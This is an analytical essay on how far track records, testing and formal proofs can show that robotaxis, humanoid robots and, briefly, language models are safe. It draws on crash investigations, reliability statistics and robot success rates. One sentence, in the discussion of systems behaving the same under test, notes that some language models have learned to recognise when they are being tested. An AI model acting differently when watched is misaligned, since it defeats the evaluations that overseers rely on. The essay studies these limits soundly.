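Investigators of two earlier disasters found that bad software was only part of the cause. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path correctly. The developers had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

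Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory automatic braking while its own system was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was watching a video on a phone. In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

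In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to clear the road and dragged the pedestrian trapped underneath. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but this was another rule that lacked an essential exception. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software about five weeks after the crash.

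California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits by the time of the repair, partly because the company had not properly told officials about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise never reopened its driverless service to the public, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

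Waymo's conduct compares well with Cruise's in at least one respect. NHTSA records that Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened. Waymo's own monitoring also detected the first school bus event, and the company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 without waiting for an order. Some of its other decisions are harder to defend. It kept driving in Austin at school bus times after the district had asked it to stop, and its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes on 9 November, after a month of similar incidents. In both cases managers, not software, decided how much risk to accept while a repair was uncertain. The NTSB has not yet published its conclusions about any of Waymo's failures in Austin or Santa Monica.

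## The assumptions the argument depends on

Waymo infers how its cars will behave from how they have behaved so far. Engineers argued about this kind of inference in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of airliners. Their calculations show how much a good record can prove.

### What testing alone can prove

The usual target for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But it is hard to find out whether the software meets the target.

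Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it. If failures come at a constant rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one in a million chance of running another billion. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. The same formula applies to a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week. After a million miles without a particular kind of failure, the fleet's chance of getting through the next week without one is only one in seven, unless the company has other evidence.

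Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target is a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

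Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

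For very low failure rates, then, the argument also needs other evidence. A developer's track record helps a little. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If Waymo's review had approved 20 releases and all had turned out to be safe, the next one would still have a nearly 5% chance of being unsafe.

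A separate safety system helps more if it is simple. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a monitor that only has to bring the car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods and start road testing with justified confidence. Waymo's validation layer is at least partly learned, so this argument supports it less strongly. Even separately developed programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

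Computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the doubt is then whether the test set-up and whatever judges the results can be trusted. The same doubt applies to Waymo's Simulator and Critic. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence available.

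Driving is an easier case than flying because the human standard is lower. Human drivers are in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles on the streets where IIHS compared them with Waymo. If they average 20 miles per hour, that is about once per 2.25 million hours, so the aviation target is more than 400 times stricter. Serious injuries happen often enough that the operator of a large fleet can compare its rate with that of human drivers, as Waymo has done.

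### Seven conditions

Even a long safety record supports a claim about future safety only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions hold for driving in general, and others hold only because of how Waymo set up its service.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Future use resembles tested use | The record covers situations that the system no longer faces |
| Harm is visible and countable | A low count may mean only that nobody noticed the failures |
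| A human benchmark exists | Nobody can say whether the measured rate is good |
| A safe state, such as stopping, is available | The system has to keep acting when it is uncertain |
| Single failures are limited and recoverable | The first failure may do too much damage for learning from it to be acceptable |
| The system changes slowly enough for evidence to accumulate | The evidence always describes an earlier version |
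| The system doesn't act differently because it is being tested | Good test results don't predict good behaviour in use |

The argument assumes that future use will resemble tested use. Waymo keeps the two close by limiting its operational design domain and expanding in steps, but cities still change. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser at NHTSA, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had measured the bus correctly, but the software rejected the measurement.

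More miles also help less if they repeat the same conditions. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a longer failure-free run can eventually reduce their confidence. An excellent car would be expected to produce a very long failure-free run, but so would a mediocre car that kept driving an easy route.

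The argument assumes that harm is visible. Collisions leave damage, and Waymo's sensors record them. Illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a collision are harder to count, as the school bus cases showed, and successful interventions are harder still. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Finding out requires reconstructing what the car would otherwise have done, and the answer depends on the model used.

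**The argument depends on a benchmark for human driving.** Police and insurers were recording human crashes long before Waymo existed, although Waymo had to adjust the data considerably. The benchmark covers crashes but not mistakes such as entering a closed lane.

The argument assumes that the car can reach a **safe state**. A taxi on a city street can usually stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do, but whether stopping is safe depends on where and when it happens. Cummings describes a Cruise car that began a left turn in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both were injured. Stopping also works badly when many cars do it together. On another occasion, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the operations centre and trapped a driver among them. Waymo makes a safe stop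 more likely by planning where its cars can pull over and, since November 2026, by staying off freeways.

**The argument assumes that failures are limited.** One crash usually harms a few people, and the company can pause the service before many more occur. The service can recover from a crash, but a victim's injuries may be permanent. Identical software can also repeat an error across the fleet, and a hacker who controlled many cars could do far more damage than an ordinary driving mistake. Waymo therefore has to help make this assumption true through gradual rollouts, caps on miles and cybersecurity.

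The argument assumes that the software changes slowly, because each update makes the earlier record weaker evidence about the current cars. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They think the only way to become highly confident that a repair added no new fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing one. That is difficult when updates are frequent.

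**The system behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.** Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars drive more carefully because they are on a test track, and much of the evidence comes from ordinary service. But car software can break this assumption. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Some language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

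### Learning through gradual deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic that many uses of AI can meet these conditions. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally and ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

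Better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Driving took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety helped determine which companies succeeded in the market. Waymo released its cars conservatively and leads the industry, while Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their explanation is plausible, particularly for Cruise, which lost its permits. But there are too few companies to separate the effect of safety from the effects of money and technical skill. Uber and Cruise also faced the worst consequences only after their cars had killed or badly injured someone.

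The feedback also depends on people being able to tell what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and contrast transport, where an injury is relatively easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to society. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a robotaxi than for a system whose harms are diffuse.

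*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis more generally, arguing that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. This fits cars well, since a car in a garage can't hit a pedestrian, but it fits less well for software that can act over a network while its developers are still testing it.

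The reliability literature supports gradual release for a less optimistic reason. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that companies will have to build confidence in safety during deployment, because any earlier claim of safety has a real chance of being wrong.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake. The post appeared on 10 November, the day before California's freeway ban. Waymo's record supports the safety claim for injury crashes on city streets, but not for freeways or for every company's cars. Someone who opposes driverless cars near road workers may be responding to a specific failure rather than simply resisting change.

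### Cummings's warnings

Cummings draws more pessimistic lessons from the same industry. Driving systems and language models both make statistical guesses based on their training data, and Cummings argues that both can therefore fail in ways nobody predicted. One example is phantom braking, when a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Those cars had human drivers using assistance features, so the complaints are evidence about a shared weakness in the technology but don't show how often robotaxis crash.

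Cummings also argues that automation moves human error instead of removing it. A driver's mistake happens just before a crash, whereas a developer's mistake can stay hidden in the software until particular circumstances trigger it. The school bus fault that Waymo introduced in August 2025 closely fits this description.

But cars can fail unpredictably in individual cases and still have a low overall failure rate. Cummings, whose examples end in 2023, wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Since then, Waymo's cars have been in about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected from its human benchmark. The measures differ because Waymo's counts only crashes with injuries, but the later record makes the earlier figure a poor guide to Waymo today.

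Cummings wants regulators with enough expertise to set operating boundaries and issue permits, much as California does, rather than a ban on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say the threat of losing a licence keeps companies in check. The main disagreement is over how far companies can be relied on to find unexpected problems themselves. Waymo found the first school bus violation itself, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but regulators had to step in when its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes.

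### Proving that a car is safe

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees instead of confidence built from experience. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components for providing them. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

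David Manheim, who works on AI risk, has sketched how this might apply to a self-driving car. Engineers would start with low-level software that they can verify mathematically and sensors with known failure rates. They would then apply responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal driving rules developed by the company Mobileye. One rule sets the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead. In simplified form, for two vehicles travelling at the same speed *v*, it is the stopping distance from the earlier formula minus the front vehicle's own braking distance:

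*vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*²/2*b*,

where *t* and *a* are again the car's delay and braking, and *b* is the hardest braking the front vehicle can manage. At 15 metres per second, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, *a* = 6 and *b* = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of about 8 metres. If it keeps that gap, the proof rules out a rear-end collision.

But if worn brakes reduce *a* to 4, the car needs about 17 metres, and the original proof no longer applies. The proof also fails if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, or if that vehicle hits something and stops faster than it could by braking. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world.

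They suggest allowing for this cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption does. If the proof is perfect but one of its assumptions fails once every 100,000 miles, the proof guarantees only that the car will have no more than ten crashes per million miles. To guarantee a rate as low as the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo reports, the assumptions could fail no more than about once every 1.5 million miles, on average. Engineers would need a lot of road data to establish that, so the proof would replace only some of the behavioural evidence.

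Manheim accepts that such guarantees are conditional and limits them to the car's own behaviour. For instance, a check that only trusted code is running could stop a hijacked car from starting. But Manheim would rely on other safeguards to stop someone from using a working car to deliver explosives, because preventing every possible crime would require giving the car far too much control over its passengers.

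Proofs also depend on a complete specification. Waymo's August 2025 release lacked an exception for school buses. If a formal specification had lacked the same exception, a verifier could have certified a car that drove past children boarding a school bus.

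## Whether the approach works for humanoid and other learned robots

Dangerous movements are harder to define and count for a robot that handles objects than for a car. A car that touches another object has usually failed, but a robot loading a dishwasher has to touch almost everything it works on, so its makers can't treat every contact as a fault. The robot must grip a glass firmly but never grip a child's fingers. Learned robots also fail far more often than Waymo's cars, though most of their failures have probably only wasted time or broken something.

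### From an instruction to a movement

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start with a model that has learned from web images and text what a fridge or a sponge looks like. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, often steered remotely by a person.

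Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It turns an instruction into movement roughly as follows:

1. A high-level model turns a task such as "clean the kitchen" into a next step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show once the robot has completed that step.
3. A large network combines the written step, the picture, recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
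4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a short sequence of commands for the joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds, which lets it settle on one of several good movements. A network that averaged its training examples might steer between a path to the left of a cup and one to the right, and knock the cup over.
5. The robot carries out some of the commands, and the cycle repeats with new images.

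Engineers can read the written step and look at the picture, so they have something like Waymo's structured representations. But neither the step nor the picture determines how hard the gripper squeezes or where the elbow goes. A separate program can calculate the arm's path from the joint commands and reject a movement that is too fast. It also needs a person's location to reject a movement that would hit them.

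A humanoid needs a further layer to stay upright. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts a Google model to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands, along with the walking speed and direction. A separate learned controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after the robot finishes the old one. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 2 metres in that time, so such a robot needs a faster system to react to people.

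### Success rates in 2026

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60–80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, though they say their dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks are really new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested the company's older π0.5 on a different set of tasks, and it averaged 24% success on the unseen ones. It also failed every attempt at two tasks it had seen, including placing cups on a holder.

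Small changes to the test setup can sharply reduce success rates. Kadam and Parsa describe a test of two older VLAs that had scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. When researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both models' success rates fell to 0%. In another test, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

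A robot's success can also depend on how its task is worded. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that an early π0.7 experiment with an air fryer succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task. Waymo passengers only choose a destination, but a robot's owner helps specify the task itself, so a safety engineer would have to consider what wording customers will use.

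Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the company's published success rates. The humanoid picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Utomo looked for a comparable table from four other robot developers and found none, so Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its failures.

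Many of these percentages also come from very few attempts. In *Whole-Body UMI* (2026), a humanoid moved a bottle between shelves in 8 of 10 trials and tossed a ball into a basket in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on the bottle task runs from 44% to 97%. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a 92.5% average on short, familiar tasks with one arm, again with 10 trials per task. Researchers can use such small samples to judge which of two methods is probably better, but they learn almost nothing about rare accidents.

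### From 95% to the record of a car

In *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), a Unitree G1 completed 120 of 125 movement sequences, or 96%. This is a good result for a walking robot, but it would be a terrible safety record because the robot failed to complete one sequence in 25.

Suppose a household robot does 30 small tasks an hour and succeeds at 95% of them, so it fails three times every two hours. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is about one every 75,000 hours if they average 20 miles per hour. In that time, the robot would fail about 112,000 times. To match Waymo's rate, it could injure someone in at most one of those failures.

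If every failure were dangerous, the robot would instead have to succeed at about 99.99996% of its tasks. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6.7 million tasks in a row without a failure. The real requirement is much less strict because failures like dropping a sock hurt nobody, though dropping a pan of hot oil might. Published success rates don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones, so we can't tell from them how far a robot is from being safe. Even in the 125 movement trials, a fall, a safety shutdown and a badly lost movement each count as one failure.

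Long jobs are harder still. A robot that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes the job about 60% of the time. The ability to recover helps a lot with mistakes that can be fixed, such as dropping a sock, but not with harm that can't be undone, such as a burn.

### Contact, falls and private homes

Waymo's validation layer can reject a path because it would bring the car into contact with something. A similar checker for a robot has to distinguish wanted from unwanted contact, and a limit on force alone isn't enough. A push of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, creates a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre when a robot's palm spreads it over 50 square centimetres. The same push through a knife tip of 0.01 square centimetres creates a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The checker therefore needs information about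 what the robot is holding as well as where the people are.

Stopping is also less safe for a two-legged robot than for a car. If a car loses power, its brakes can still hold it in place, but the robot falls over. If a 65-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 510 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from more than 7 metres. Switching the robot off in an emergency, the standard remedy for a factory arm, could make it fall on the person it was endangering.

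The American manufacturer Agility Robotics has tried to give its newest humanoid a better safe state. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and is probably more stable. But kneeling takes time and power, so it works when the robot detects a person early but not when the battery or a leg fails.

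The variety of homes is another problem. Waymo can map a city's streets and drive them with specialists before it carries passengers, but a robot company can't test its robot in every customer's kitchen beforehand, and a kitchen changes whenever somebody leaves a bag on the floor. Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. If one home in 50 has something that makes a robot dangerous, a test in six homes would miss it about 89% of the time.

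The cameras that could record a home robot's failures also film people in their homes. Utomo notes that Google requires users of its robotics models to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people come near the robot. The rule is reasonable, but a company that respects privacy in homes may see much less of what its robots do there than Waymo sees of what its cars do on public streets.

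### How many injury-free hours a robot needs

Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with police records of human crashes, but no equivalent database covers people and robots doing household chores. The nearest substitute is probably workplace injury records.

US private employers record about 2.35 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, or one per 85,000 hours if each worker works 2,000 hours a year. They also have about 3.5 deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers, or one per 57 million hours. By the rule of three, a fleet of robots would have to work three times that many hours without such an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

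| Event | Rate for US workers | Robot hours needed without one | Time for 100 robots, 16 hours a day | Time for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury | 1 per 85,000 hours | 255,000 | 5 months | 2 days |
| Death | 1 per 57 million hours | 171 million | 290 years | 3 years |

A company with a few hundred robots could therefore collect enough hours to assess its injury rate fairly quickly. Agility had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article doesn't report whether anyone was hurt. Even with no injuries, those hours would rule out only rates above about one injury per 22,000 hours, almost four times the human rate. A fleet with exactly the human rate would have a 47% chance of getting through 65,000 hours without an injury.

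But this benchmark is the wrong one for robots, because it mostly counts workers who hurt themselves, for instance by straining their backs or falling off ladders. Any injury a robot causes is to someone else, so its injury rate should be compared with how often human workers injure the people around them. That must happen considerably less often than once per 85,000 hours, so a robot that matched the national injury rate could still be far more dangerous to work beside than a person.

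The benchmark can also understate the safety benefit of robots. A robot that takes over heavy lifting prevents some back injuries, but its own record doesn't include this benefit. To measure it, a company would have to compare total injuries, including those to repair staff, in similar warehouses with and without robots.

Robot hours are a poor measure of exposure as well. An hour in a crowded kitchen could be riskier than a week behind a wall, where a robot has little opportunity to hurt anyone. Agility's previous models had to work behind physical barriers, so even a perfect record from them would be weak evidence about the new model, which the company built to work without barriers. Injuries per hour with a person within reach would be a more useful measure, and robots with good sensors could record those hours automatically.

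The national average also mixes offices with building sites, and it leaves out homes, where no employer records injuries and the people nearby may be toddlers or frail adults. As with Waymo's cars, hours logged before a major software update would be weaker evidence of safety after it. The 255,000-hour figure is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for a particular workplace, not as proof that a robot is ready for a home.

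### What robot makers have already borrowed

A walled-off area in a factory is an operational design domain (ODD) with an unusually clear boundary. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, operates in nine customer facilities, including those of the car parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing business. Its previous humanoid, the Digit 4, was known mainly for stacking plastic bins. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained to a reporter that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure (presumably in feet). The barriers make the robots safer but less useful, much as staying off freeways does for Waymo's cars.

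A barrier also works only while people stay outside it, and maintenance brings people inside the ODD when something has already gone wrong. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes how a worker in 2018 adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked for a restart to check the repair, and then entered one robot's area while it was running.

Agility unveiled the Digit 5 in September 2026. It detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and software that the company describes as a safety control mechanism directs the response in real time. Diez said "the path to getting to the home is through industry". That path is staged deployment in Waymo's sense, but the last step, into the home, is larger than moving from one city to another, because factory workers have training and a supervisor and can expect to find a robot in the same place every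 day.

Separate safety controllers resemble Waymo's validation layer. In Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task, watches for people and can stop the VLA. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. On Google DeepMind's benchmark for detecting people within a metre, it scored 93%, up from 51% for the version released in April. According to Utomo, the new model follows safety instructions 98% of the time, up from 47% for the earlier model.

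This is rapid progress, but 93% is far too low for a last line of defence. If people approached a robot 100 times a day and the benchmark were representative, the model would misjudge seven of them. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes several layers of protection, including traditional physical safety measures. A simple distance sensor that cuts the robot's speed could catch many of the reasoning model's errors, because the sensor doesn't depend on the same network. Google's documentation leaves the remaining risk with the customer: "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot".

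Waymo's remote assistants only advise the car, but a home robot's remote operators can control it directly. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. A remote operator can make a robot useful before its software is good, and the recordings help train the software. But *Autonomous Driving and Robotics* (2026) points out that if people always take over in the hardest situations, nobody finds out what the robot would have done alone. As with Waymo's remote staff, a good safety record would then reflect the robot and its operators together. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover, but this is harder to do when the outcome depends on details such as how a wet plate slips through rubber fingers.

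Simulation is therefore probably the part of Waymo's approach that robot makers can borrow least directly. Waymo mostly simulates objects that should stay apart, whereas a robot's simulator has to reproduce friction, cloth and spilled liquid. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes a general-purpose Google model that built a simulated pedal bin and practised with it so that a four-legged robot could learn to step on the pedal. This is useful for training but weaker as evidence of safety, because the same model built both the test and the behaviour. Kadam and Parsa found few works that measure how well simulated success predicts real success. One simulator's results correlated strongly with reality, but its developers had checked it on only two robot setups.

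### Injuries and lawsuits so far

The clearest public dispute about humanoid safety is over potential harm rather than an actual injury. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid company Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door when it malfunctioned. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired Gruendel for poor performance. A full-size robot could plausibly be that strong, but this isn't evidence of how often such a malfunction would happen near a person.

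Simpler robots that already share space with the public have led to injury claims. A woman in Tempe, Arizona, sued Starship Technologies in July 2026, alleging that one of its food delivery robots had knocked her down in a university parking garage in 2023 (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). A cyclist in New Jersey also planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over an alleged collision with a robot (Cortright, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, 2026). These robots move slowly on wheels and have neither a humanoid's arms nor its tendency to fall.

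Calculating a rate from such cases requires knowing how many hours the robots worked near people. The small number of humanoid cases probably reflects how few of these robots have worked outside barriers, though it could also mean that they are safe. Court records are also too slow to warn a company about its current software, since the Starship lawsuit came almost three years after the alleged injury.

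### Standards for robots that must balance

ISO, the international standards body, said in its proposal for a new standard that the existing ones didn't cover walking robots in factories. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, excludes industrial sites.

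According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also absorbed an earlier document containing limits on force and pressure, and it replaced the term "cobot", meaning a robot that works near people, with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because an arm that is safe with a sponge may not be safe with a blade. But assessing each application suits a general-purpose humanoid badly. The assessor needs to know the task, tool and workspace in advance, and each new spoken instruction can start a new application.

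The proposed standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, applies to machines that could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO was consulting its members on it. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. A separate second part is planned on integrating such robots into particular applications. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing the standard, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Agility has already unveiled a humanoid for work without barriers and plans to expand in Europe early in 2027.

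Robots in homes fall under ISO 13482. According to ISO, a revision of the standard was in its final approval stage in June. The new edition will cover personal and commercial service robots and address physical contact between robots and people. The policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision has a serious gap, because it offers no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Companies would still choose their own pass marks, as with Waymo's release criteria.

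China has moved faster. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids, and says that the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence while North American practice certifies the workspace. Certifying the robot would suit a machine that does many jobs, but it would require a test of general competence that predicts behaviour in unfamiliar places. The LIBERO results show that test scores can be very poor predictors of that behaviour.

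### Levine, Brooks and Vanhoucke

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and one of the researchers behind π0.7, thinks robots should start useful work early in a narrow role. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine argued that the experience robots gain in that role can improve them and so widen it. Levine also thinks handling objects is more forgiving than driving, because a robot can often correct a mistake, such as a badly folded shirt, and learn from it.

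Levine's research supports part of this. When Ai and colleagues left the robot's earlier autonomous attempts out of the training data, π0.7 got worse on every task they compared. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that learns from a robot's attempts and from human corrections, which roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. Levine also acknowledges the limits of π0.7. He told the reporter, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'", although it can manage if somebody talks it through the steps.

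Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum cleaner company iRobot, worries much more about the body that the software controls. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advised people to stay at least 3 metres away from full-size walking robots. These robots put a lot of energy into keeping their balance, and if one falls, that energy can go into a person nearby. Brooks also argued that the danger grows much faster than the robot's height. A robot half as tall with the same proportions has an eighth of the mass and falls half as far, so its fall releases a sixteenth of the energy.

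Brooks doubted that anyone would certify humanoids to share space with people until there was a safer way for them to walk. The Digit 5 will test that prediction, but so far there is only a design and a promise. Brooks is a founder of a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest here, as Levine does in robots that learn, but the physics doesn't depend on either interest. Claims Journal's report also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

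Vincent Vanhoucke led robotics at Google DeepMind before joining Waymo, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Distinguished Engineer at Waymo Vincent Vanhoucke Unpacks the Breakthroughs and Bottlenecks* (2025). In Wing's *Waymo’s Vincent Vanhoucke on Embedding AI into Physical Systems* (2025), he distinguishes between systems that are valuable for their normal performance and systems whose exceptions cause all the problems. An assistant that helps a programmer becomes more valuable when its answers improve from 80% right to 90%. If the same model changes live software with nobody checking, that improvement no longer solves the main problem, which is "what happens when things go wrong."

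Vanhoucke's example is about code, but it helps show where Levine and Brooks disagree. Levine's method learns from each failure, so it works on frequent, harmless failures but poorly on rare injuries. A robot that starts by failing at 5% of its tasks would have to halve its failure rate about 17 times to reach one failure in 75,000 hours, and in the later rounds it would have few failures to learn from. Engineers have to find the rare, dangerous failures by analysis and staged tests, as Waymo does, or make the machine physically unable to do much harm.

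Robot makers can take the second course more easily than Waymo can. A car has to be heavy and fast to be useful, but a robot that folds laundry doesn't, and it doesn't need legs in a flat with no stairs. The robots in the π0.7 experiments are arms, some on mobile bases. A light, slow arm with a stable base could gather the experience Levine wants with much less of the risk that worries Brooks, though its owner would still have to keep knives out of its reach.

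## Bounded use, staged release and safety cases for language models

Keeping knives out of a robot's reach limits the harm it can do, however badly its software performs. A company can similarly limit the harm a language model can do by choosing which tools and data the model can use. AI developers have also adopted their own forms of staged release and safety cases, but they know much less than Waymo about how often their systems cause harm.

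### Drawing a boundary around a model

In 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed defining an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems, as carmakers do for automated driving. Engineers can't list a system's hazards until they know where it will be used and what it will do there, and a model that answers questions from anyone on any topic doesn't come with that description.

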